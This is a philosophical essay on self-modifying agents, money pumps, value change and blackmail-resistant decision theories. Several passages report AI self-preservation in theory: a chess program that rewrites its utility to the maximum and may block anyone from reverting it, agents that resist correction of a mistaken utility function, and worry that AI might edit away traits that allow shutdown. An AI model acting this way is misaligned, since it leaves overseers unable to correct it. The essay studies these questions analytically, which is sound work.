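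If the couple kept separate accounts, neither would be certain to lose. The wife would gain 30p if it rained, and the husband would gain 40p if it didn't. An agent's earlier and later selves are like the couple with the joint account, because the later self has to do without whatever the earlier self spends. Sharing an account gives people a reason to coordinate their bets, but it is hard to see how it could make their opinions irrational when the same opinions would be fine with separate accounts.

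Miller agrees with Christensen that the cases are alike but draws a different conclusion. In computing, a "Byzantine failure" occurs when parts of a system that have to agree give conflicting reports and nothing catches the error. Miller argues that an agent open to such failures is equally vulnerable to an ordinary Dutch book, one spread over time, and one that exploits a disagreement with somebody else, so there is no principled reason to count only the ordinary kind against the agent. An agent free of such failures could be ideally rational in a very strong sense, though Miller does not think humans should be held to that standard.

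Briggs resists the comparison with a couple because inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. People may change their beliefs, but they should not adopt policies for changing them that make no sense given what they believe now. To separate real incoherence from mere self-doubt, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks whether they would still lose money if the agent's beliefs were different. The woman who expects to take the drug loses only because she will take it; if she stayed sober, she would not buy her ticket back. Briggs concludes that the Dutch book for conditionalization, unlike the one for Reflection, reveals incoherence. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a stricter test, on which the bets must lose however we interpret the claims they are about. The argument for Reflection also fails that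 test, but the paper leaves open whether any argument for conditionalization succeeds.

One of Briggs's examples comes close to an edit of values. An agnostic is considering a doctoral programme whose professors all think people may choose what to believe, and she expects to leave it 90% sure that God exists. She should give weight now to what she will think then if she regards the programme as an education, but not if she thinks it will ruin her standards. Someone considering an edit to her values has to make the same judgment about the person she will become. Briggs also allows that a drug might expand the mind enough to outweigh the damage it does to one's beliefs, in which case one should choose to be incoherent. The first speaker in the opening conversation could say the same about values.

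Hedden's view that rationality applies only to single decisions is stronger here than it was for circular preferences. In that case, Gustafsson could reply that the candidate wants the same things throughout, but the young and old noblemen want different things. Hedden also notes that philosophers who call circular preferences irrational because they cause losses have been reluctant to call changes in preference irrational for the same reason. If the young man and the old man each decide sensibly given their own values, Hedden sees no further agent who could have made a mistake.

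Even so, the nobleman has spent $100,000 and gained nothing. Hedden grants that a rational attitude can be harmful enough that it is rational to want, or try, to get rid of it. A self-editing agent can act on this. Unlike Christensen's husband, who has to live with his wife's opinions about rain, it chooses the later self that will share its account. If it creates a later self that will undo its purchases at a loss, it has been careless with its money, even if neither self ever makes an irrational choice.

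### Payments for changing one's values

So far the trader has profited from a change that the agent made for its own reasons or could not prevent. He might also pay for the change itself. In *Algorithm dependent problems with self modification*, a mother offers to buy her self-modifying child lunch if the child will edit itself to find meat repulsive. She can tell when it is lying, so it can't take the lunch and keep its tastes. The child compares a lifetime without meat against the price of one meal, and declines. (She could have used a threat instead, which raises the problem of blackmail.)

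The child judges the offer by its present values, so if it predicts the consequences correctly, it will never accept a payment that is too small by those values. The essay suggests that this case is easy because wanting to eat meat does not seem valuable in itself. The child can treat its taste for meat as a means to pleasant meals and work out what those meals are worth. It would be harder to put a price on a value that one also wants to have. The essay gives the example of not wanting to want to kill people, even if God promised to step in before anything happened. An agent can also want its values to change. Pettigrew's Giang cares about seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to care about frivolity a little more. He might accept an edit that made him do so without being paid.

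A single offer is much safer than a series. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he does not want people to die. But he accepts $1 million for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Suppose the offer is repeated, and at each stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most five percentage points more murderous than he is at that point. He plans to stop after five pills, when he is still 95% Gandhi. But at 95% he is comfortable with dropping to 90%, so he takes a sixth pill. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and he continues until he is on a killing spree.

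Gandhi loses no money, so this is not a money pump. If a hundred pills use up his reluctance, he has $100 million and no regrets. The dealer's two deals left the agent worse off by both its old values and its new ones, but only the original Gandhi would call the result of the pills a disaster. The series also differs from the walker's repeated crossings of the lawn, where one man with fixed preferences came to dislike the result of his own actions. Gandhi finds each pill acceptable when he takes it, and by the end he no longer holds the values that would make him object.

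The slide depends on each Gandhi failing to predict what the next will do. Suppose instead that they all look ahead, and each wants as much money as possible without ending up more than five points below his current level. We can work backward from zero. A Gandhi at 5% or below would take all the remaining pills. A Gandhi at 6% would refuse the next one, because his successors would then go all the way to zero, six points below him. Anyone between 7% and 11% would continue to 6% and stop there, so a Gandhi at 12% would refuse. The stopping points recur every six points, up to 96%. The original Gandhi can take four pills, collect $4 million and trust his successor to refuse the fifth.

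This protection is fragile because it requires every later Gandhi to reason well and to know where the series ends. If the pills stopped working at 1% instead of zero, the first stopping point would be 97%, and he would take three. Alexander recommends a Schelling fence, an arbitrary limit that the agent commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. By this reckoning, an oath he was sure to keep would be worth an extra $1 million to him. At 95% he would be eager to make a new oath at 90%, so breaking the first one has to carry a heavy penalty.

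Earlier work proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that it can harm an agent with limited rationality, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Such an agent can start with the right goals and gradually lose them. Consistency at every step is therefore a poor safeguard for a self-editing agent that makes small errors in predicting what its next self will do.

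### Weighing past, present and future values

Whether the final Gandhi is glad he took the pills is a poor test of whether he should have. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards one option. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but they may approve only because it changed their values. Relying only on the values one has when choosing also seems wrong, because Erik would then buy a trip to a theme park that his ninety-year-old self will hate.

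According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard argue that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Pettigrew thinks there is one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. To decide, he takes a weighted average of how these selves value each outcome and chooses the option that does best on that average.

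His example of Aneri shows how much depends on the weights. She is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values self-direction nearly as much as conformity, so police work would frustrate her now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more. The work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose she currently rates conservation at 8 and police work at 3, and would rate police work at 9 after a few years in the force. If her present self has a weight of *w* and her future self has a weight of 1 − *w*, police work scores 9 − 6*w*. Conservation scores 8 whatever the weights, because it would leave her values unchanged. She should therefore join the police only if *w* is less than a sixth.

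The same method can protect the agent with the painting. If it gives equal weight to its values before and after the edit, the painting is worth $60 to it at both times. It will not buy at $90 or sell at $30, so the dealer cannot exploit it. But if at each time it gives three-quarters of the weight to its current values, the painting is worth $80 to it before the edit and $40 afterwards. Unless it looks ahead, a dealer can sell it the painting for $75 and buy it back for $45. Averaging removes the exploitability completely only if the agent uses the same weights at both times. Pettigrew denies that exploitability implies irrationality, so he need not regard the $30 loss as proof that unequal weights are a mistake.

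Equal weights also require the agent to respect values it has deleted. After the edit, it would have to turn down $45 for a painting worth $20 to it, because it used to value the painting more. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. If friends invite her to join their band on the day a university offers her a place, few of us would say that her old wish should count for much. Averaging also assumes that different selves' values can be measured on one scale. Money provided the scale for the painting, but there is no obvious way to compare how strongly Blandine once cared about music with how strongly she now cares about physics.

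Future values are a further problem when an agent can choose them. Police work scored well for Aneri only because the job would change what she wanted. If future selves count heavily, a self-editing agent could raise the score of almost any option by planning to become someone who loves it. The original Gandhi could cite the final Gandhi's satisfaction as a reason to take the pills. To rule this out, the agent would have to give less weight to some possible selves because of what they would value, but it can judge them only by the values it is thinking of editing.

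## What the power to edit one's values adds to the argument

An agent that judges every possible edit by its present values will usually find no reason to make one. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that such an agent would still edit its values to remove inconsistencies. His subject is AI systems that can rewrite their own software, but the argument would apply to anything with that power.

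Omohundro imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Memphis, it drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and sets off again. It uses up time and fuel without ever improving its situation by its own values. Unlike the candidate, who lost money to a scheming dean, it does this without anyone exploiting it. The candidate could have refused any option worse than one she had already had. If this agent did the same, it would drive to Chicago once and stay, because it likes New York less than Memphis.

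Traders gain by exploiting irrational behaviour in their customers, and species gain by exploiting it in their competitors, so markets and natural selection both tend to remove it. But they act only on weaknesses that a rival is exploiting now. A self-improving system that examines its own design can consider every weakness that anyone might ever exploit. Omohundro expects it to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", until it behaves as expected utility theory requires.

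Omohundro bases the last step on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which he says shows that any agent that does not maximize expected utility can be exploited. Thornley pointed out that the theorem does not show this. The shopper who could not rank an apple against an orange kept his money by routinely refusing certain offers. A system that looked for its weaknesses one by one might therefore remove its circular preferences and leave its preferential gaps alone. Omohundro's argument gives better support to the prediction that an agent will remove circular preferences than to the prediction that it will come to satisfy expected utility theory as a whole.

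### Editing only when an exploiter appears

An agent that can change its values whenever it likes could instead keep its inconsistencies and remove them only when somebody tries to exploit them. When the dean begins to describe his offers, the candidate could edit her values to rank contract A first, then refuse every offer and leave with A for free.

Gustafsson discusses a version of resolute choice in which an agent that adopts a plan also revises its preferences so that it wants to carry the plan out. He replies that if an agent needs new preferences to escape exploitation, the old ones still seem irrational. The money pump fails against such an agent, but he considers this "a victory for money-pump arguments".

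Gustafsson's reply relies on his premise that preferences which are irrational in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. Without that premise, the candidate's edit shows only that her old preferences were unsuited to a meeting with the dean, just as taking off a coat to swim doesn't show that it was wrong to wear it in the snow. Since Gustafsson accepts the premise, he can fairly conclude that her old preferences were irrational, but she still has her contract and her money.

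He also argues that the escape can fail, for the reason he gave about agents that can bind themselves. Editing may cost the candidate more than the dean's $20, in which case she will pay the dean and keep her circular preferences. Whether an agent can protect its resources by editing therefore depends largely on how much the edit would cost when it was needed. If the dean demanded an answer in ten seconds and the candidate needed an hour to edit herself, she could not make the edit in time.

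We can compare early and late repair with a simple inequality. Let *L* be what the agent would lose if somebody exploited it, and let *p* be the chance that this happens before it can edit itself. Let *c* be the cost of editing, and let *v* be what the inconsistency is worth to the agent, perhaps because it would have to give up something it cares about to remove it. The agent should edit early if

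*p* × *L* > *c* + *v*.

This slightly understates the case for early repair, because an agent that waits and spots an exploiter in time still has to pay for the edit. The difference is small if exploiters are rare.

Suppose editing costs the candidate $5, her inconsistency is worth $50 to her, and she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught. If she could lose only $60, she should wait, because the risk is far too small to justify giving up $55 now. But suppose the exploiter would use the ruinous version of the upfront pump and take a million dollars. Waiting would then cost her $100 on average, so she should edit. Early repair becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $550,000. A single ruinous offer can therefore outweigh any number of small ones. She could lose $60 to the dean, edit herself afterwards and regard the money as a fee for the lesson, but she would have no such chance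 to learn if she lost everything in the first exchange.

The ruinous pump, however, is less of a threat to an agent that can edit itself quickly. The pump works on an agent with foresight only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. An agent that sees its circular preferences are about to lose it a million dollars will give up $55 to change them. For such an agent, *p* is the chance that it cannot finish the edit between hearing the offers and having to answer. That may be far smaller than the chance of ever meeting an exploiter.

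The power to edit therefore affects both sides of the inequality. Easier editing lowers *c*, which favours early repair, but faster editing lowers *p*, which favours waiting. If an agent could edit itself instantly and effortlessly, and always recognized exploiters, *c* and *p* would both be zero. It should edit early only if 0 > *v*, which is false if the inconsistency is worth anything to it. On this reckoning, a being with complete control over its values has the least reason to make them consistent in advance, whereas the second speaker in the opening conversation expected it to have the most reason to make them consistent.

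Real agents do not always recognize exploiters. The dean's original scheme worked on a candidate who treated each exchange as if it were her last, and she would have seen no reason to edit her preferences until the money was gone. An agent that puts off the repair has to watch for exploiters, and that effort counts against whatever the inconsistency is worth. The driver between Memphis and Chicago starts losing at once, even without an exploiter. It should edit its preferences, or at least adopt a rule about when to stop, as soon as the fuel it would otherwise burn is a greater loss than making the change.

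### Three ways to break a circle

An agent that decides to remove a circle, early or late, still has to choose which preference to give up. Reversing any one of the three would be enough.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York |
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago |

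All three rankings are consistent, and each puts a different city on top. The agent can't choose between them by asking where it would rather end up, because it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Whichever edit it considers, there is another it would rather make.

The agent can therefore lose money even by trying to become consistent. Suppose a technician is about to make the edit that puts Memphis first. He offers to go ahead as planned for $20. If the agent refuses, he will offer the New York edit for free, and if it refuses that too, the Chicago edit for free. If it refuses all three offers, it gets the Memphis edit without paying. This is the same as the dean's upfront scheme. If the agent prefers Memphis to New York by more than $20, the same backward reasoning leads it to pay the technician for the edit he was already going to make.

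Gustafsson shows that a milder edit may not remove the problem. The agent could become indifferent between Chicago and Memphis, instead of preferring Chicago, and keep its other two preferences. If it prefers Memphis to New York, it should still prefer Memphis when moving there carries some small charge. If it is truly indifferent between Chicago and Memphis, the same charge should make it prefer Chicago. It then prefers Memphis with the charge to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis with the charge, so its preferences are circular again.

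Replacing the preference with a gap works better, because the agent can still leave the two cities unranked when one of them comes with a small charge. Petersen's results show that the remaining preferences would no longer force the agent into a sure loss when it knows what its choices lead to. But it would still have to decide which preference to replace. If it stops ranking Chicago against Memphis, Memphis becomes the only city that it ranks below no other. Replacing one of the other two preferences would put New York or Chicago in that position instead.

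The values behind the preferences might help it decide. The candidate's circle shows how, if we assume that each title is worth a fixed amount of salary to her. Let *x* be the salary she would give up each year to be an associate professor instead of an assistant professor, and let *y* be what she would give up to be a full professor instead of an associate. She prefers A to B and B to C, so *y* and *x* are each more than $500. But she also prefers C to A, so *x* and *y* must add up to less than $1,000, which is impossible if each is more than $500.

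If she puts A first, she accepts that the two promotions together are worth more than $1,000 a year to her. If she puts B first, she decides that the step from associate to full professor is worth less than $500 a year, and if she puts C first, she decides that the step from assistant to associate is worth less than $500 a year. She might choose by thinking about why she wants a title at all, or by giving up whichever preference she feels least strongly. Either method goes beyond consistency, which rules out keeping all three preferences but allows any two of them.

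### Values that endorse themselves

The agent will probably be satisfied with its choice once it has made it. If it has put Memphis first, it would refuse a further edit in favour of Chicago, because that edit would lead it to move to Chicago, which it now likes less. The same reasoning applies if it has put Chicago first.

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, explains that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and that an AI system that cared only about making paperclips would refuse to stop caring about them, because there would then be fewer paperclips. Both would choose to keep their values, so reflection would not bring those values closer together. Yudkowsky calls such a case a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom".

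Yudkowsky contrasts this with ordinary mistakes. A self-improving system that misunderstood general relativity would probably correct itself as it learned more about the world, but a system that wanted paperclips instead of human flourishing would not, because by its own values nothing is wrong. He thinks the same may be true of decision rules and of the probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence. In a comment on his article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that such differences will not correct themselves, but he suggests building a system that defers to what people would endorse on reflection. The agent with the three cities could similarly defer to somebody else about where to live if it trusted their judgment, though it would then be relying on a value outside its circular preferences.

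Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would preserve its goals. In one version of their model, each action has two parts: the agent does something in the world, and it chooses the utility function (the numerical scale on which it values outcomes) that it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function. The agent adds up the utility it expects from each future step, giving less weight to later steps, and chooses the action with the highest total. The paper compares three kinds of agent that calculate this total differently.

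| Agent | Values it uses to judge a future step | How it expects to act after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | those it will have at that step | as if it had made no edit |
| Ignorant | those it has now | as if it had made no edit |
| Realistic | those it has now | according to its edited values |

The hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the highest possible score, 1, to everything. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10, the highest total any policy can reach. In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. It then has no further reason to win at chess, although it may have a reason to stop anyone from changing it back. The hedonistic agent resembles one that gives all the weight in Pettigrew's average to its future selves. Correctly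 predicting how it would act after the edit would not change the result.

The ignorant agent has no such aim, but it does not realize that an edit will change its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent between editing itself and not editing itself, and could ruin itself by accident.

The realistic agent uses its present values to judge what its edited self would do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it chooses its first policy optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no edits. The newer theorem is more reassuring because it shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful edits, however the agent breaks ties.

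The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, and its guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices actually lead to. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor what it observes depends directly on its edits, so an edit can make a difference only by changing what the agent later does.

Omohundro had also argued that agents would preserve their goals, but he listed three exceptions. An agent might care about the contents of its own utility function, for example by wanting its stored function to equal zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might give itself a desire to retaliate in order to deter threats, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. In each case the edit matters for some reason besides its effect on the agent's later choices, so none contradicts the theorem. He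 considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more serious, because other agents who can see an agent's values may treat it differently.

These results do not show that an inconsistent agent would make itself consistent. The agents in the model have utility functions from the start, and no utility function can represent circular preferences. Such a function would have to give Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. The theorem can explain why the agent would protect whichever city it ranked first, but not why it would rank that city first.

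Goal preservation also makes a mistaken repair hard to undo. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If the designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Likewise, an agent that removes a circle from its preferences early may make permanent a choice it would have made differently with more experience. This is a reason to set *v* above zero even for an inconsistency the agent does not enjoy.

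More recent results on the stability of agents depend on similar conditions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. They assume that an agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks, and prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once then never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is because for every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it.

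If an agent decides one action at a time, the argument needs a further assumption about how the agent coordinates with itself. Suppose somebody asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of having chosen, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time, although pressing green twice would be better. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues exclude these cases by assumption, but admit that their argument relies too heavily on that assumption, and they present their proofs as preliminary sketches.

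### Contracts between conflicting aims

In his talk, Omohundro remarked that a system is often irrational as a whole because two or more of its rational parts conflict. Wentworth and Lorell, whose argument against preferential gaps Petersen was answering, start from a related idea. In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that nobody can exploit a committee whose members each have a veto, even though the committee cannot rank all of its options. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign a contract that completes the committee's preferences. If a person's conflicting values are like members of a committee, the person would have the same reason to edit them.

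In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. The table shows how much each likes the toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David exchange one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both would exchange mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two pizzas.

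Suppose that on half of their evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and a waiter offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and he offers pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they refuse every offer, and John's average score is 1.5 and David's is 2. If each gives up one veto, John accepts anchovy for mushroom and David accepts pepperoni for anchovy. They then eat anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5. Under the contract they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so their preferences have no gaps left.

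The contract may be unfair if the offers are unbalanced. Suppose the waiter offers anchovy for mushroom on only a quarter of the evenings and pepperoni for anchovy on the rest. If both men gave up their vetoes, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would not sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide part of the contract. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, they can expect as much anchovy as before, with pepperoni in place of all the mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

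Wentworth and Lorell claim that this method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but cannot rank either of them against a third. The nurse is such an agent, since she cannot rank the research post against the hospital post with or without the extra £500. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent can always gain by completing them. Unlike a money pump, the argument does not need a hostile trader. A broker could charge John and David a fee for arranging the contract and still leave them both better off.

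They offer this as an intuitive argument and list several problems with it. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the present exchange when they use their vetoes. They may not both want the contract if they expect different offers, and bargaining can break down.

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the gaps. He proposes that an agent reject any series of exchanges if another available series would end in something at least as good by all of the agent's values and better by at least one. It can choose arbitrarily among the rest. This rule has the same effect as his policy of refusing anything worse than a rejected option, but it also makes the agent take later gains into account. If John and David had a mushroom pizza and knew that they could exchange it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they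 would make both exchanges without any contract, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

He thinks the argument for completing preferences therefore faces a dilemma. An agent that foresees the exchanges can get the pepperoni without changing its preferences. An agent that does not foresee them may miss the pepperoni, but it will not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. We would not call someone irrational for failing to buy a winning lottery ticket if they did not know it would win.

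Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers it will get. When the waiter offers to swap their mushroom pizza for anchovy, John and David may have no idea whether he will offer pepperoni later. Thornley replied that they can treat the swap as a gamble. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that pepperoni will follow. If they accept the anchovy, John gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2 from mushroom, and David gets 2.75, compared with 1. The pair cannot rank the gamble against the mushroom pizza, so they make no mistake by keeping what they have.

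Another commenter objected that they would still do better to accept. If pepperoni follows, they get something they both prefer to mushroom, and if it does not, they get anchovy, which as a pair they do not rank below mushroom. Thornley answered that a rule requiring an agent to prefer such gambles would make its preferences circular. We can see this with the nurse, using coin tosses:

1. The research post is better than a toss between the research post at £500 less and the hospital post at £500 more. If the toss gives her the research post, she is worse off, and if it gives her the hospital post, she cannot rank the results.
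2. By the same rule, that toss is better than the hospital post at its original salary.
3. The hospital post is better than a toss between the hospital post at £500 less and the research post at £500 more.
4. That toss is better than the research post at its original salary, which is where she began.

Thornley also points out that completing one's preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the nurse does not look ahead and takes the hospital post with probability *p*. In half the cases she might face, taking the research post would later bring her an offer of the hospital post with £500 more, so she misses a gain if she takes the hospital post first. In the other half, the posts are reversed. Her probability of missing a gain is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. If the first kind of case came up 60% of the time, she could reduce that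 probability to 40% by always taking the research post. To do better, she would have to look ahead, and then she could follow Thornley's rule without closing her gap.

Wentworth and Lorell have a stronger case when the gains are spread over many separate occasions, as with the waiter's evenings. But a single agent may be able to collect those gains without a contract. Before the agent knows which offer it will get, a plan to accept every exchange is better on both scales in the table than a plan to refuse every exchange. When the offer comes, accepting it goes against none of the agent's preferences, because the agent cannot rank the two toppings. John and David need a contract because on a mushroom evening John would rather keep his veto. An agent with both men's tastes can just follow the plan, unless one of its values can block it as John could.

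An agent might still edit away the gaps in its preferences. Thornley concedes that it may be indifferent to completing its preferences, because turning a gap into a preference would not make it choose anything it now ranks lower. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to become a murderer, but the shopper has no similar reason to refuse a dollar to become someone who prefers oranges. The possibility of such edits worries Thornley because he hopes gaps will make AI systems willing to be shut down.

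## Whether consistency protects against blackmail

The second speaker in the opening conversation also warned, without giving an argument, that inconsistent values would leave a being open to blackmail. In every scheme so far, the trader made his money from offers that the agent was willing to accept. The candidate could have turned down all of the dean's offers and left with the contract she came with, but someone who refuses a blackmailer may suffer the threatened harm. A blackmailer can also threaten anyone who has something to lose, while a money pump only works on someone whose preferences have a particular defect.

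The second speaker might argue that an agent can resist threats only if it knows how much each harm matters to it and takes the same view every time. An agent with inconsistent values can't do that, so it will give in more often. This argument assumes that consistent values would protect an agent and that inconsistent values make it an easier target.

### What a consistent victim does

Suppose a threatener demands 4 units of money and threatens a harm that the victim would count as a loss of 10. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 1.

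| Outcome | Victim | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, victim pays | −4 | +4 |
| Threat, victim refuses, threatener does the harm | −10 | −1 |
| Threat, victim refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

The victim's preferences are consistent. It would rather lose nothing than lose 4, and would rather lose 4 than lose 10. If it decides each case as it comes and believes the threat, it pays. If it doubts the threat, it still pays if it thinks refusing is more than 40% likely to bring the harm, because its expected loss from refusing is then more than 4.

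Once the victim has refused, doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off by 1, so if he also decides case by case, he will back down. A victim that knows this will refuse. The threatener therefore needs to bind himself, for example with a machine that does the harm automatically unless the victim pays.

Suppose the threatener has such a machine but knows that this victim refuses every threat. He would lose 1 by threatening the victim, so he doesn't, and the victim loses nothing. A high enough chance of refusal also deters him. If the victim pays with probability *q*, the threatener expects to gain 4*q* − (1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above one fifth.

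The victim that pays and the one that refuses can rank the outcomes the same way. An agent with consistent values can either choose case by case or adopt a policy for all such cases, and in this game whether anyone threatens it depends on which it does. An agent with inconsistent values can also have a policy of refusal. For example, the candidate could refuse all threats and still have circular preferences among her three contracts.

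Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar case in which an AI system with consistent preferences has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and she can stop it only if the system sends her $100 million. She will deploy it only if she is confident that the system will pay. A system that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, pays because the virus is already in place by then. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus, but she would not have deployed it against a system that would refuse to pay.

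The same preferences would be vulnerable to a different scheme under another decision rule. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman who has heard a rumour that termites will cost her $1 million. She receives a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest and infallible predictor, who sends it only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. If she follows evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news, she pays, because paying would show that her house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so a causal decision theorist would keep the money.

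### Theories that refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including the effects on anyone who predicts that output. Levinstein and Soares presented the theory in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim that follows functional decision theory refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. It reasons that she would threaten it and it would lose $1,000 if its decision procedure led it to pay, but that she would almost certainly never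 have started the program if the procedure led it to refuse.

Under the theory, the victim does not always refuse to pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusal then costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so the victim still refuses. If the chance of error were above 0.1%, the victim would pay.

The main objection is that this reasoning doesn't apply once a threat has been made. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and is certain he will never face a similar choice again. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. People who refuse may be less likely to receive threats, but this man can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

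If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, then under functional decision theory the man should refuse only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. The cases in which refusal looks absurd would therefore be very rare, but anyone in such a case would be ruined for refusing to pay $1. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* complains that disputes about decision theories usually end with appeals to situations of zero probability. The complaint would be fair if the blackmailer never made mistakes, but Schwarz stipulates that she occasionally does.

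He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do better, but over whole lives those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters. Even that depends on the world they live in, he points out, since somebody might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem and not on how it reaches its decision. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness and no general method for working out what else would be different if a decision procedure had a different output.

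The disagreement resembles the one between McClennen and Gustafsson about whether rationality applies to whole plans or to individual choices. A self-editing agent might hope to avoid the dispute by editing itself to refuse blackmail before any threat arrives. Under causal decision theory, this makes sense if the blackmailer will examine the agent after the edit.

But Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant in which the researcher makes her prediction from a copy of the system's original source code. The system can still edit itself before she decides whether to deploy the virus. If it reasons causally, it thinks no edit it makes now can change her prediction. It therefore expects her to make the same decision either way, and if she is going to deploy the virus, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it leaves itself unedited. If it were certain of the threat, it would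 pay $49 million to stop somebody from turning it into a refuser.

The system can escape only if it recognizes that the old code will reason as it does and reach the same conclusion. If it decides to become a refuser, the researcher will predict that decision from the copy and never deploy the virus. Being able to edit its values doesn't help the agent unless it already makes decisions in a suitable way.

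### How inconsistency could make threats easier

Inconsistent values might make an agent more vulnerable to blackmail, though consistent ones are not enough to protect it. Suppose the dean could replace the candidate's contract without her consent. He could threaten to replace A with B, B with C, or C with A, and she would pay to prevent any of these changes. If she started with A and refused to pay each time, and he carried out all three threats, she would be back at A and he could begin again. If she instead ranked A first, B second and C third, he would have no worse contract to threaten her with once she had C.

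Circular preferences could plausibly increase exposure to blackmail in this way, but neither Soares and Fallenstein nor Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they do. The victims in their examples have consistent preferences.

A threatener might also use one of a person's values against another, for instance by threatening a man's father to make the man break a promise to a friend. This works just as well on someone who knows exactly how the two values compare. The man is vulnerable because he cares about his father, and making his values consistent would not change that. He could stop caring about his father, but then he would give up what he wanted to protect.

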